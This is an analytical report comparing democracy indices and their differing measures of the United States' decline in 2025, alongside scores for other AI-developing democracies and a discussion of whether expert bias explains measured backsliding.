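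The sample also leans heavily liberal on the main dispute in American constitutional law. Bright Line Watch calls people legal conservatives if they think the Supreme Court should follow what the Constitution meant when it was written, and legal liberals if they think the Court should follow what the Constitution means today. Only 34 respondents, or 14%, were legal conservatives.

Among all the legal experts, 94% considered Trump's second term a greater threat to the rule of law than his first, and 91% considered it a greater threat than Biden's presidency. Among legal conservatives, the figures were 73% and 57%. The survey included so few legal conservatives that the 57% has a margin of error of about 17 points, so it does not establish that most of them hold this view.

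In UCLA Law's *Legal experts say rule of law has hit its lowest point* (2026), Nyhan says that experts "across the political spectrum see important threats". That is accurate about threats, but legal conservatives did not see a decline in the rule of law, which they rated about the same in 2026 as in 2015 and higher than in 2024. They were also the only group to place the United States closest to an imaginary country with a strong rule of law. Bright Line Watch suggests that they may think the system is working better now but fear what Trump could still do to it.

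Eight in ten legal experts said that federal officials in Trump's second term fail to comply with court orders somewhat or very often, compared with one in ten who said so about the Biden years. Among legal conservatives, 43% said it about the Trump administration and 14% about Biden's, but the group was too small for the difference to be statistically significant. Independent evidence of noncompliance comes from the chief federal judge in Minnesota, who listed 96 orders that the immigration enforcement agency ICE had disobeyed in January 2026 alone.

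Courts normally presume that government officials act lawfully and in good faith unless there is clear evidence otherwise. Only 41% of the judges, 24% of the lawyers and 17% of the professors thought the federal government still deserves this presumption. If judges act on that doubt, the government will have to prove claims that courts used to accept without evidence, which could become a check on the executive.

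The lawyers' accounts of their own workplaces are harder to dismiss as political opinion. Asked about the current administration, 18% said that fear of government action had affected their firm's choice of clients or cases somewhat or very often, compared with 2% for the Biden years. Trump's orders against law firms are an obvious source of this fear.

Forty-seven percent of the judges worried about harassment if they ruled against the government, and 7% worried about violence. The survey included only 21 judges, so one changed answer moves such a figure by about five points. In a larger *New York Times* survey of 65 federal judges in October 2025, 72% disagreed that the Supreme Court was using its emergency docket appropriately. In the 2026 survey, 65% disagreed, which is not a significant difference.

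The Rule of Law Lab and Berkeley Judicial Institute's *Threats to the Independence of the Federal Judiciary* (2026) adds interviews with 34 federal judges appointed by presidents of both parties. It concludes that attacks on judges are "profoundly eroding the rule of law". Judges who agree to an interview about threats may be more worried than their colleagues, so the study is better evidence that some judges feel under pressure than of how many do.

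## Why the measures disagree about the size of the American decline

V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index (LDI) for the United States fell by 24% in 2025, while Freedom House's score fell by 3.6% and the EIU's by 2.5%. Two other measures fell further than V-Dem's. *Century's New Democracy Meter Shows America Took an Authoritarian Turn in 2025* presents one of them, the Democracy Meter, a new rating from The Century Foundation, a progressive think tank. The other is Polity, an older dataset on political regimes whose publisher, the Center for Systemic Peace, no longer considers the United States a democracy.

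### The scores side by side

| Measure (scale) | 2015 | 2024 | 2025 | Fall since 2015 | Fall in 2025 | Fall in 2025 as share of scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-Dem LDI (0 to 1) | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 33% | 24% | 18% |
| V-Dem EDI (0 to 1) | – | 0.84 | 0.74 | – | 12% | 10% |
| Freedom House (0 to 100) | 90 | 84 | 81 | 10% | 3.6% | 3% |
| EIU (0 to 10) | 8.05 | 7.85 | 7.65 | 5% | 2.5% | 2% |
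| Bright Line Watch experts (0 to 100) | – | 67 | 58 | – | 13% | 9% |
| Democracy Meter (0 to 100) | – | 79 | 57 | – | 28% | 22% |
| Polity (−10 to +10) | +10 | +8 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 40% |

The Bright Line Watch row compares November 2024 with the survey that ended on January 7, 2026.

Percentage declines can mislead because they depend on where a scale puts its zero. On Polity's scale of −10 to +10, the United States fell from +8 to 0 in 2025, a decline of 100%. On a scale of 0 to 20, the same change would be from 18 to 10, or 44%. The three main indices are easier to compare because the United States scored between 75% and 84% of the maximum on each in 2024.

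Scales also differ in how far apart they place countries. The 179 scores that Nord and colleagues list for 2025 have a standard deviation of about 0.26, so the American fall on the LDI was about 0.7 standard deviations. The American fall on Freedom House's scale would be as large only if its scores had a standard deviation of about 4 points out of 100, and they vary far more than that. If Freedom House and EIU scores are spread over their scales about as widely as V-Dem's, the American falls on them were roughly 0.12 and 0.08 standard deviations.

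The United States also fell further in V-Dem's ranking (31 places among 179 countries) than in the EIU's (six places among 167). Freedom House publishes no official ranking. On all these comparisons, the V-Dem fall is about five to ten times as large as the other two. If the EIU score had fallen by 18% of the scale, the United States would have been at 6.05, just above the hybrid regimes.

### The Century Foundation's Democracy Meter

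Nate Schenkkan designed and scored the Democracy Meter. He was previously Freedom House's director of research, according to *New Democracy Index Finds American Democracy ‘Collapsed’*. Other Century Foundation experts assessed his scores, and a panel of three staff members confirmed them. The meter has 23 questions in four groups and covers only the United States.

| Group | Points available | 2024 | 2025 |
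|---|---|---|---|
| State institutions | 30 | 22 | 10 |
| Media, civil society, business and universities | 30 | 26 | 20 |
| Rights | 25 | 19 | 15 |
| Elections | 15 | 12 | 12 |
| Total | 100 | 79 | 57 |

State institutions account for 12 of the 22 lost points, and 6 of those come from the executive branch, which fell from 9 to 3 out of 10. The Century Foundation's *United States Democracy Meter 2025 Scoring* explains each score. The United States fell from full marks to zero on whether civil servants are free of partisan tests, because new rules required federal workers to demonstrate loyalty to the president and his agenda. It fell from 4 to 2 on whether the executive obeys the law. The government had ignored a court order to pause some deportations, but it had also released detainees and reassigned unlawfully appointed officials when courts ruled against it.

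Elections count for only 15 points, which makes the fall larger. With equal weights for the four groups, the total would have dropped by 19 points instead of 22. If elections counted for half of the total, it would have dropped by about 13.

A bigger weakness is that the Century Foundation did not score 2024 until late 2025, when its staff already knew what had followed. They tried to exclude later events, but people who score two years together may exaggerate the contrast between them. The meter's 57 matches V-Dem's 0.57 only by coincidence, so it does not confirm V-Dem's score. The meter has no scores for other countries, so readers cannot tell how low 57 is.

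Some of the questions go well beyond the government's conduct. The Century Foundation's *U.S. Democracy Meter Scoring Rubric* (2026) includes a four-point question on whether news and social media act responsibly. The United States lost a point on it for 2024, partly because Elon Musk had shifted the platform X to the right. Many conservatives would not consider that shift a loss for democracy. However, the deduction lowers the 2024 score, so it doesn't inflate the fall in 2025.

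### Polity and the "presidential coup"

Polity rates how a country chooses its chief executive, what limits that person's power, and how political groups compete. A country needs a score of at least +6 to count as a democracy. The US government funded the project from 1994 until February 2020, when it withdrew the money after a consultant wrote an algorithm to produce the scores automatically. The Center for Systemic Peace has published only occasional updates since, so Pew Research Center leaves Polity out of its charts.

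The American score fell from +10 to +8 in 2016, when the Center judged that political competition had become factional. It was +5 at the end of 2020 and +8 again for 2021. The Center treated the Supreme Court's ruling of July 1, 2024, which gave presidents broad immunity from prosecution, as the start of a change of regime. It lists Trump's inauguration on January 20, 2025, as a successful "presidential coup" and gives the United States a score of 0 from that day.

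Limits on the executive matter most in this score. The Center still describes American elections as competitive, but it puts the president's authority in the lowest category, "unlimited". Under Polity's coding rules, moving from the top category to the bottom one lowers the score by seven points, which is nearly all of the eight-point drop.

Federal judges later struck down Trump's orders against law firms, and the Supreme Court ruled against his tariffs. These rulings are hard to reconcile with the description "unlimited". The Center also assigned the score to the first day of the term, before the administration had a record, even though it states that Polity measures political practices "rather than promises or proclamations". Victor explains in *The US is No Longer a Democracy. Will It Stay That Way?* that the Center's verdict also takes into account Trump's criminal indictments and convictions.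 These may be reasons for alarm, but an election winner who takes office on schedule has not carried out a coup in the usual sense. Polity's zero is therefore poor evidence of how much American democracy changed during 2025.

### Checks on power or personal freedom

The organisations differ in how much of their score depends on checks on the president. V-Dem's score for legislative constraints, which makes up a third of the Liberal Component Index (LCI), fell by 0.25. Freedom House's closest equivalent is its question on whether elected leaders determine policy, which took one point off the United States' total out of 100. A zero on that question would have taken off only two more. The Democracy Meter allots 20 points to Congress and the executive branch, and the United States lost nine of them.

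Freedom House gives more weight to personal freedom. For example, it awards up to 16 points for personal autonomy and individual rights, and the American score in that category stayed at 14. The small fall in its overall score is a reasonable measure of how much most Americans' freedom in daily life has changed. The larger fall in V-Dem's score better reflects changes in the checks on a president's power.

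### Weights and multiplication

Even if V-Dem averaged the electoral and liberal parts of its index instead of partly multiplying them, the American fall of about 0.13 would still be more than four times the fall in Freedom House's score, with each measured as a share of its own scale.

The same test can be run in reverse by multiplying Freedom House's two component scores instead of adding them. *Freedom in the World 2025* (2025) gives the United States 34 out of 40 for political rights and 50 out of 60 for civil liberties in 2024. The scores for 2025 were 32 and 49. If Freedom House multiplied the shares of available points, the overall score would have fallen from about 71 to 65 out of 100. That is nearly twice the published fall but less than a third of V-Dem's, so the choice between adding and multiplying explains only a small part of the gap.

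### Coarse scales and cautious analysts

Freedom House's analysts can change a question's score only by whole points, whereas a V-Dem score can move when some of the experts change their minds. V-Dem's score for freedom of expression fell by 0.21 between 2023 and 2025, while Freedom House's score for free and independent media did not change in 2025.

However, coarse scales alone should not make an index understate change. Suppose conditions worsened by 0.3 points on each of Freedom House's 25 questions and the analysts rounded each score to the nearest whole number. Seven or eight questions would probably have been close enough to a lower score to drop by a full point, so the total would fall by about the right amount, 7.5 points.

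Freedom House's analysts normally lower a score only when a particular event justifies it, so its total score can fall too little. V-Dem's model does not require such an event before a score falls. The EIU's analysts seem to be cautious too, since their scores changed by a net of only one and a half points across 60 questions.

Trump's first term offers some evidence that this caution delays declines in Freedom House's scores. In 2017, V-Dem's score fell by 8% of its scale and Freedom House's by 3%. By the end of 2020, V-Dem's score had fallen by 10% since 2016 and Freedom House's by 6%, so Freedom House had partly caught up. Events in 2020, including Trump's refusal to concede, also contributed to its later fall. If the delay is real, Freedom House may take off more points for 2026 even if conditions do not get worse. The EIU's score fell by only 0.06 out of 10 during the first term and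 never caught up.

### Dates of assessment

Bright Line Watch's expert rating fell by 14 points between November 2024 and April 2025, but by only 9 if the comparison ends at the turn of the year.

The measures also cover different events because their cut-off dates differ. The 2025 scores from V-Dem and the Century Foundation leave out the American capture of Nicolás Maduro on January 3, 2026, but some experts in Bright Line Watch's winter survey answered after it. Polity's +5 describes the end of 2020, before the attack on the Capitol. The Center lists that attack as an attempted coup, but its Polity score for 2021 is back at +8.

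Differences in dates matter most for comparisons with Bright Line Watch and Polity. They explain little of the gap between the three main indices, which all cover the whole of 2025.

### Public opinion in the EIU index

Political participation and political culture, the two categories that rely most on surveys, make up two-fifths of the EIU's index, and the American scores for both appear unchanged in 2025. The average of the other three categories fell from 8.04 to 7.71, or by 0.34 before rounding, while the published overall score fell by 0.20. On those three categories alone, the EIU's fall would be about the same share of its scale as Freedom House's.

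These categories also affect the level of the score. The Economist Intelligence Unit (EIU) classed Portugal as a full democracy in 2024 even though its participation score was 6.11, far below the American 8.89. With Portugal's participation score, the United States would have scored 7.29 overall instead of 7.85. In the overall score, high turnout and other political activity partly offset the EIU's low rating of how the country is governed.

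Opinion data therefore explain much of the difference between the declines measured by the EIU and Freedom House, but not why V-Dem measured a much larger one. The main reasons are probably the weight V-Dem gives to checks on the president and the caution of the other two organisations' analysts, unless V-Dem's experts overstated the change.

### What the measures agree on

Every measure in the table fell in 2025. V-Dem, Freedom House, the EIU and Polity also recorded a decline between 2016 and 2020. *Beyond Polarized Narratives* (2024), published by International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation in Stockholm, lists the United States among seven countries that backslid between 2017 and 2021. International IDEA uses some V-Dem data in its indices, so its finding is only partly independent of V-Dem's.

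The measures agree much less about the years between Trump's terms. V-Dem's score rose by 0.06 from 2020 to 2023 and Polity's returned to +8, while Freedom House's stayed at 83 and the EIU's slipped by 0.07. In 2024 the three main indices moved in different directions, with V-Dem's score falling by 0.04, Freedom House's rising by one point and the EIU's not changing.

For 2025, the measures largely agree on what got worse. Weaker checks on the executive, or worse functioning of government more broadly, account for much of the fall at V-Dem, Freedom House, the EIU and the Century Foundation, and for almost all of it in Polity. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), which compares the United States with other backsliding countries, also sees clear signs of executive aggrandizement. V-Dem, Freedom House and the Century Foundation all lowered their scores for freedom of expression, and the EIU cites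 pressure on the media as one reason it lowered its civil liberties score.

The measures also agree that elections held up through 2025. V-Dem's stable election score is weak evidence because it mostly carries over from 2024, but Freedom House, the EIU and the Century Foundation could have lowered their scores and did not. However, none of them had a new national election to assess.

The measures differ far more in their labels than in their findings. Freedom House still classed the United States as Free at the end of 2025, and the EIU classed it as a flawed democracy. V-Dem reclassified the country from a liberal to an electoral democracy. The Century Foundation describes the government as behaving like an authoritarian state, although the foundation's published method sets no score at which a democracy becomes authoritarian. Only Polity places the United States below its own threshold for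 democracy.

### The dispute over "competitive authoritarianism"

Some political scientists prefer the label competitive authoritarianism, which none of the three main indices uses. Steven Levitsky of Harvard and Lucan Way of the University of Toronto developed it to describe other countries and never imagined how people would come to apply it, according to NPR's *Is the U.S. slipping into 'Competitive Authoritarianism?'*. Their *Foreign Affairs* essay, *The Path to American Authoritarianism*, warned that the United States could become a competitive authoritarian country. Levitsky, Way and Ziblatt (2026) argue in *The Price of American Authoritarianism* that it now has.

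In their view, the opposition can still win elections in such a system, but the system is authoritarian because the government uses prosecutors, regulators and public money to punish its critics. Criminal cases against Trump's opponents, his orders against law firms and the pressure on universities fit this description.

Kurt Weyland, who studies democracy and authoritarianism at the University of Texas at Austin, rejects the label. In Michigan Public's *Hundreds of scholars say U.S. is swiftly heading toward authoritarianism* (2025), he points out that Hugo Chávez in Venezuela and Nayib Bukele in El Salvador pushed through new constitutions that concentrated power in their hands. He considers those constitutions the breaking point and thinks the leaders' overwhelming popularity made them possible. Bukele's approval rating has exceeded 90%, whereas Trump won just under half the vote in 2024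 and had 43% approval in a poll the following spring. By February 2026, Weyland was increasingly confident that the American system could withstand Trump (Michigan Public, 2026).

The law professor Jonathan Turley goes further and rejects the idea that Trump is a would-be autocrat. He told the same reporters that the administration has legitimate complaints about liberal bias in the media and universities, though he does not think they justify all of its methods. *Democratic Resilience in the United States* falls between Weyland's and Levitsky's positions. It acknowledges severe backsliding but argues that competitive authoritarianism faces important obstacles.

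Weyland and Levitsky are partly answering different questions. Weyland's evidence is about whether Trump can make his power permanent, but a president can punish critics without a new constitution or a 90% approval rating. Levitsky's evidence is about how the government treats its opponents now, and it does not show that the government has already made elections unfair.

Bright Line Watch offers a milder term, "mixed democracy". Its experts' rating of 54 in September 2025 put the United States close to an imaginary democracy of this kind, according to Morris in *Experts now rate the U.S. as a "mixed" or "illiberal" democracy*. Elections there are competitive, but opposition campaigns face disadvantages, prosecutors are open to political influence and courts rarely overturn the executive's actions. The description of the courts fits the United States poorly, since judges blocked many of Trump's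 policies in 2025.

"Competitive authoritarianism" describes some of the administration's conduct in 2025 better than the electoral system. The scores for that year contain no evidence that elections had become less fair. But pressure on the media, lawyers and campaign groups can make a later election less fair even if the voting rules stay the same, so the November 2026 midterms are a better test of the label than the 2025 scores.

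## Scores of the other democracies that develop advanced AI

V-Dem recorded a statistically significant change since 2015 in only two of the nine other democracies that develop advanced AI or supply what it needs. India's score on the Liberal Democracy Index (LDI) fell and South Korea's rose. The table also gives the Freedom House and EIU scores, with the year each score covers.

| Country | LDI 2025 | World rank (LDI) | LDI change since 2015 | Freedom House | EIU |
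|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 0.80 | 9th | Not significant | 89 (2024) | 7.99 (2024) |
| Germany | 0.78 | 15th | Not significant | 95 (2024) | 8.73 (2025) |
| South Korea | 0.74 | 22nd | Significant rise | 83 (2025) | 7.75 (2024) |
| Canada | 0.74 | 23rd | Not significant | 97 (2024) | 9.08 (2025) |
| Japan | 0.73 | 24th | Not significant | 96 (2025) | 8.48 (2024) |
| Taiwan | 0.70 | 29th | Not significant | 93 (2025) | 8.78 (2024) |
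| United Kingdom | 0.69 | 30th | Not significant | 92 (2024) | 8.34 (2024) |
| Israel | 0.59 | 48th | Not significant | 73 (2024) | 7.80 (2024) |
| India | 0.26 | 105th | Significant fall | 63 (2024) | 6.96 (2025) |
| United States | 0.57 | 51st | Significant fall | 81 (2025) | 7.65 (2025) |

Nord and colleagues plot the LDI scores for 2015 on a chart without printing the numbers, so the table gives only the direction of the significant changes. They count a change as significant only if the intervals for the two years do not overlap. Most of these scores have a standard deviation of about 0.05, so a country marked "not significant" could still have lost almost 0.10 in ten years.

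The order of the top seven countries also means little. France leads the United Kingdom by 0.11, about 1.5 times the standard error of the difference if the two errors are independent. V-Dem's categories are no more informative. V-Dem classifies Canada, at 0.74, as an electoral democracy, but South Korea, also at 0.74, and Taiwan, at 0.70, as liberal democracies.

### The United Kingdom

In 2026, Nord and colleagues listed the United Kingdom as an autocratizing country for the first time. They give 2020 as the last year before the decline, so it began under a Conservative government and continued after Labour took office in July 2024.

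A country is listed only if its Electoral Democracy Index (EDI) falls by more than 0.1. The British EDI was 0.77 in 2025, so it must have been at least about 0.87 in 2020. The United Kingdom took five years to cross this threshold, compared with one year for the United States. If nothing else had changed, a fall of that size in the EDI would have lowered the British LDI from about 0.79 to 0.69.

Nord and colleagues attribute most of the British decline to lower freedom of expression and the media, which they put at its lowest level in decades. They name two indicators, freedom of academic and cultural expression and media self-censorship. They list an indicator only if experts' ratings of it fall by at least 0.5, usually on a scale from 0 to 4.

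The two indicators do not show which events caused the British decline. Laws passed in 2022 and 2023 gave the police more power to restrict protests. In 2025 the government banned the group Palestine Action as a terrorist organisation, and police then arrested many people for holding signs supporting it. These measures restrict protest more directly than they restrict newspapers or universities. Self-censorship is hard to observe, and it can come from social pressure or fear of libel suits as well as from the state. Bermeo's definition of backsliding requires state action, and neither indicator shows how much of the decline meets that definition.

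Britain still scores well on checks on the executive. Its Liberal Component Index (LCI) is 0.90, compared with 0.87 for Canada and 0.75 for the United States, so the British decline does not follow the American pattern.

The other organisations' scores give little support to V-Dem's finding. Freedom House's score of 92 is high, and the EIU still classed the United Kingdom as a full democracy in 2024. The EIU also reported that 19 of the 21 countries it counts as Western European kept or improved their scores in 2025. These organisations' coarser scales could have missed a gradual change in the climate for speech, but a fall that only one organisation detects, mainly in a single component, is weak evidence that British democracy is eroding.

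### South Korea

South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on December 3, 2024. The National Assembly voted to lift it within hours and impeached him later that month. The Constitutional Court removed him from office on April 4, 2025, as State Media Monitor's *South Korea* records, and voters elected Lee Jae-myung in June. Yoon's declaration was closer to an attempted self-coup than to gradual erosion, but raters had to decide how much a failed attempt should lower a country's score.

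In *Korea's democracy rated 'flawed' after martial law*, Kim (2025) reports that the EIU lowered South Korea's score from 8.09 to 7.75 and its rank from 22nd to 32nd. The Asia Business Daily's *Aftermath of Yoon Seok-yeol's Martial Law* attributes the whole fall to two categories, functioning of government and political culture. It reports that the score for functioning of government fell from 8.57 to 7.22, but 7.22 is too low to fit the published overall score. A score of 7.50 fits, and would mean a loss of one and a half points across the category's 14 questions.

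The EIU also lowered South Korea's political culture score by half a point, bringing the total deduction to about two points, more than it deducted from the United States for 2025. It therefore penalized a failed declaration of martial law and the deadlock that followed more heavily than the first year of Donald Trump's second term. That ranking is defensible if the attempt itself counts heavily, but harder to defend if the main question is whether institutions held, because South Korea's parliament and courts stopped their president completely.

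Freedom House lowered South Korea's score from 83 to 81 for 2024, taking one point from political rights and one from civil liberties. It restored both points in 2025, according to Freedom House's *South Korea*.

V-Dem's 2025 report moved South Korea from liberal to electoral democracy and described autocratization as ongoing, according to The Asia Business Daily's *South Korea, a Country Moving Toward Dictatorship... Not a Liberal Democracy*. After a new round of V-Dem ratings, Nord and colleagues class the country as a liberal democracy again and give 2023 as the last year of the decline, before the martial-law declaration. One possible reason is that the National Assembly had already suspended Yoon from office by December 31, the date V-Dem's scores describe.

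South Korea's EDI has since risen by at least 0.075, just short of the 0.1 that would put it on V-Dem's list of democratizing countries. The significant rise in its LDI is a separate finding, which covers the ten years from 2015 rather than 2025 alone. Park Geun-hye was president in 2015, and the Constitutional Court removed her too, in 2017. The ten-year change therefore compares a troubled presidency with the recovery from a later one.

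The recovery has limits. State Media Monitor notes that South Korea's press-freedom ranking improved as reforms to protect media independence took effect. But over the same period, the country introduced new liability for false information, and the executive publicly criticised broadcasters.

### Israel

In January 2023, Benjamin Netanyahu's government proposed to let a simple majority in parliament override the Supreme Court and to give the governing coalition control over choosing judges. That July, parliament passed one part of the plan, a law that stopped courts from striking down government decisions as unreasonable. The Supreme Court annulled the law in January 2024 by eight votes to seven. In March 2025, parliament passed a law that gives politicians more influence over judicial appointments, starting with the next parliament.

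V-Dem's Democracy Report cited less predictable law and the government's attacks on the judiciary when it stopped classifying Israel as a liberal democracy for 2023. But the change in Israel's LDI since 2015 is not significant, and its LCI of 0.85 is still above the American 0.75. These scores are consistent with the Supreme Court's annulment of the only major part of the government's judicial overhaul that had taken effect.

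Israel's low overall score is due more to its EDI of 0.69 than to its LCI. Its LDI would be about 0.72 if its EDI matched Canada's, but only 0.65 if its LCI matched Germany's. The dispute over the courts explains why Israel changed category, but not most of the gap between Israel and the higher-scoring democracies.

The EIU classes Israel as a flawed democracy. It reports that Tunisia was the only country in the Middle East and North Africa whose score fell in 2025, so Israel's score stayed the same or rose.

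All three organisations score the occupied territories separately from Israel. V-Dem classes the West Bank as an electoral autocracy, with an LDI of 0.11, and Gaza as a closed autocracy, with an LDI of 0.06. Freedom House also treats them as two territories, while the EIU combines them in one entry for Palestine.

Scoring the territories separately matters for the Israeli score because Israel's army controls much of the West Bank, where Israeli settlers can vote in Israel's elections and their Palestinian neighbours cannot. Separate scores make sense for comparing conditions in different places, and they show very poor conditions in the territories that an average would hide. But they also exclude from the Israeli score millions of people over whom Israel holds great power. Readers who think a democracy should answer to everyone it governs will find 0.59 too high.

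### India's three ratings

The organisations disagree about India more than about any other country in the table. V-Dem has classed it as an electoral autocracy since 2017. One sentence in the 2026 report calls it an electoral democracy, but this is an error, as the report's tables show. Freedom House has rated it Partly Free since its assessment covering 2020. The EIU calls it a flawed democracy, the same label it gives the United States.

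They agree much more about the direction. According to Nord and colleagues, India's LDI was about 0.57 in 2008, the same as the American score for 2025, and has since fallen by 0.31. They cite attacks on journalists, civil society groups and the opposition under Prime Minister Narendra Modi and his Hindu-nationalist Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP). However, they date the start of the decline to 2009, and Modi took office in 2014, so his government cannot be responsible for all of it.

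The EIU cut India's score by 0.33 in 2025, more than it cut the American score, and India fell to 47th place. The EIU cites electoral violence and uneven law enforcement. Since 2011, only five countries have fallen further than India in the EIU's civil liberties category.

India scores 0.38 on V-Dem's Electoral Democracy Index, with a standard deviation of 0.046. This is well below the usual minimum of about 0.5 for a democracy, so V-Dem does not treat India as a borderline case. The best evidence against classifying India as undemocratic is the 2024 national election, in which the BJP lost enough seats to need coalition partners, clearly showing that votes count. Opposition parties also govern several large states.

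V-Dem's category can include countries that hold contested elections under unfair conditions. In the months before the 2024 vote, a federal agency arrested Delhi's chief minister, a leading opponent of Modi, and the tax authorities froze bank accounts belonging to Congress, the largest opposition party. The EIU's label suits people who judge a democracy mainly by whether its government can lose power, while V-Dem's suits those who put more weight on how freely the opposition can campaign. But V-Dem's label does not adequately reflect how competitive Indian elections still are.

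### The Indian government's objections

In March 2021, after Freedom House downgraded India from Free, India's Ministry of Information and Broadcasting called the report misleading and incorrect. It argued that parties opposed to the national government ran many states after free elections organised by an independent commission. It also pointed out that the states are responsible for policing.

The point about elections was correct but did not rebut the downgrade, because Freedom House still gave India a high score for political rights and deducted points that year only for civil liberties. The point about policing is more relevant to who deserves the blame than to the score, because Freedom House rates the freedom people have in a country, whichever level of government restricts it.

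In 2022, Sanjeev Sanyal and Aakanksha Arora of the prime minister's Economic Advisory Council published a more thorough critique, *Why India Does Poorly on Global Perception Indices*, which covers Freedom House, the EIU and V-Dem. They object that all three rely heavily on the opinions of a few unnamed experts, and that many of the questions are too subjective to answer consistently for one country, let alone use to compare many.

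V-Dem partly answers the first objection by publishing each expert's ratings without the expert's name. A government that disputes its score has an obvious reason to want those names. Freedom House gives written reasons for its scores, which India's government can contest point by point. The EIU's rating of India is the mildest of the three but the hardest to defend, because outsiders cannot check the answers behind it.

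V-Dem's written answer levels and anchoring vignettes reduce subjectivity but do not remove it, especially in comparisons between countries. Subjectivity is therefore a stronger objection to India's rank of 105th than to the finding that India has declined, because that finding depends mainly on comparing India with its own past.

Sanyal and Arora's best argument is that recent scores implausibly put India back at about the level of the Emergency of 1975 to 1977, when Indira Gandhi's government jailed opponents, censored newspapers and postponed elections. The problem persists in Nord and colleagues' finding that the average citizen of South and Central Asia now has the same level of democracy as in 1976. They name India as a main cause, though Afghanistan, Bangladesh and Pakistan also contributed.

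Similar totals can come from different combinations of strengths and weaknesses, as V-Dem says about the United States and 1965, but that explanation is less convincing for India. In 1976 the Indian government had suspended most of what the EDI measures, while in 2024 the opposition won enough seats to end the ruling party's majority. The comparison gives good reason to doubt how low V-Dem places India, but less reason to doubt that India has declined, because Freedom House and the EIU, which don't use V-Dem's experts, also recorded a fall.

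The two officials were also worried that the indices could affect India's credit rating, because the World Bank uses them in its governance indicators. They recommended that the government press the World Bank for more transparency and that Indian research institutes build their own indices. A financial motive does not make the criticism wrong, but an index built to improve a country's rating would face the same doubts about bias.

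### Canada and the other stable countries

Canada's EIU score rose by 0.40 in 2025, the most of these democracies and the third-largest rise in the world, moving it from 14th to 9th place. The EIU attributes the rise to higher scores for the functioning of government, political culture and civil liberties, and describes it as a continued recovery from a sharp fall in 2023. Turnout in the April 2025 election was 69%, the highest since 1993.

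Some of this improvement reflects public mood. The EIU cites the high approval ratings of the new prime minister, Mark Carney, and Canadians' stronger sense of control over their lives, and suggests that Trump's hostility towards Canada helped to unite the country. All of this could happen without any change in Canada's institutions, so the rise has the same weakness as the EIU's 2016 downgrade of the United States. V-Dem, which does not use public opinion surveys, recorded no significant change in Canada over the decade.

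France returned to the EIU's "full democracy" category in 2025, after being just below the threshold of 8. The EIU attributes the change mainly to personal freedoms returning to their pre-pandemic level. France has crossed this threshold several times, so the new label means little. V-Dem ranks France 9th in the world and the EIU ranks it 26th, which shows how much a rank can depend on the choice of questions.

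Germany's EIU score did not change in 2025, but it fell three places because other countries improved. Its LCI of 0.97 is the fourth highest in the world.

Japan and Taiwan were also steady. Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan rated second freest country in Asia by Freedom House* (2026) reports scores of 96 for Japan and 93 for Taiwan, whose score fell one point from the year before. Freedom House puts South Korea 13 points below Japan, while V-Dem's scores for the two are almost equal. The problems Freedom House describes in South Korea include difficulties with minority rights and bans on pro-North Korean activity that also restrict legitimate political speech.

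### The group without the United States

The EIU says democracy stabilised in 2025 in the "world minus one", the exception being the United States. More than 85% of the countries it classes as full or flawed democracies kept or improved their scores. L'Orient Today's *US earns its lowest ever score on freedom index* quotes Cathryn Grothe, a co-author of the Freedom House survey, who likewise describes free countries as "staying relatively stable".

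However, leaving out the United States hardly changes the averages. The 0.20-point fall in the American score lowered the EIU's average for 167 countries by about 0.001. Among the ten democracies compared here, the average LDI is 0.66 with the United States and 0.67 without it. India lowers the average much more, and leaving out both countries raises it to 0.72.

The United States lost three Freedom House points in 2025. Bulgaria was the only other Free country to lose as many, so the United Kingdom, France, Canada and Germany each lost two at most. Besides the United States, India is the only country in the group with a large, well-supported decline, and that decline has taken more than fifteen years.

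Seven of the nine countries have an LDI of 0.69 or higher, which would make them a steadier base for any plan to share AI leadership among democracies. But they hold only part of the roughly 18% of AI compute outside the United States and China.

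## Whether expert bias explains the measured decline

Nearly every score discussed so far depends on someone's judgement, so a country's score can fall because its raters changed, even if the country did not. In 2024 the American political scientists Little and Meng argued in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* that this may have happened worldwide. They found almost no sign of a global decline in facts that take little judgement to record. The debate over their article produced several tests of expert bias. All use data from before 2025, so none covers the year in which the American score fell furthest.

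### The facts that did not decline

Little and Meng call an indicator objective if several qualified people with the same information would record the same answer. The winner's share of the vote is objective in this sense, but whether an election was "free and fair" is not.

Their main indicator is how often governing parties lose elections. Leaders who ban opposition parties, control the media or put loyalists in charge of counting votes usually do so to stay in power, so if more leaders were succeeding at this, fewer governing parties should be losing. In data up to 2020, governing parties lost increasingly often between 1980 and 2000, and the rate then showed no clear trend. If anything, winners' shares of votes and seats shrank.

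Formal limits on leaders did not weaken either. The share of countries with term limits rose after the Cold War and then stayed level. Between 2000 and 2018, leaders at the end of their last permitted term tried to stay in office in 60 of 234 cases and succeeded in 34, with no clear trend. The number of journalists jailed for their work rose after about the year 2000, while the number murdered fell steadily after about 2008.

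Little and Meng averaged twelve indicators into an index. It kept rising slowly after 2000 and was close to its record high in 2020, while the V-Dem and Freedom House averages slipped.

They offer two explanations for the gap. One is that raters became harsher. In their model:

measured change = real change + change in the bias that raters share

Expert bias would look like a real decline only if it grew over time, because a constant bias cancels out when scores from different years are compared. News coverage and academic writing about democratic backsliding grew much faster than any index fell, and experts who read it may have begun to see the same conduct as more threatening. Many experts also live in the United States, where worry about Donald Trump could have influenced their ratings of other countries.

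The other explanation is that autocrats now weaken democracy in subtler ways that only an expert would notice. Little and Meng find this less convincing because leaders who had become better at subtle manipulation should be winning more elections, and they are not.

They say that the evidence for a global decline is too weak, and that rater bias probably explains at least part of the gap. They don't say that the belief in a decline is wrong. They accept that Hungary and Venezuela backslid, and they take no position on whether the United States became much less democratic under Trump.

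### Tests on V-Dem's own ratings

Knutsen and colleagues, of the V-Dem project, looked for "bad-vibes bias" in the expert ratings. If a gloomy mood had affected all experts, scores should have fallen almost everywhere. Between 2012 and 2022, the Electoral Democracy Index (EDI) fell significantly in 32 countries, rose significantly in 11 and did not change significantly in more than 100. Yearly changes also have not become more alike across countries. These results are evidence against a mood that lowers every country's ratings equally, but not against one that lowers ratings only for countries with a lot of bad press.

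V-Dem's experts may also revise their old ratings, and those who have grown more pessimistic might lower earlier scores they now consider too generous. Knutsen and colleagues compared the 2019 and 2023 releases and found that fewer than 1.4% of experts had changed their scores, with no consistent move towards pessimism. This evidence is limited, because an expert who became stricter but left their old scores unchanged would produce the false decline that Little and Meng suspect.

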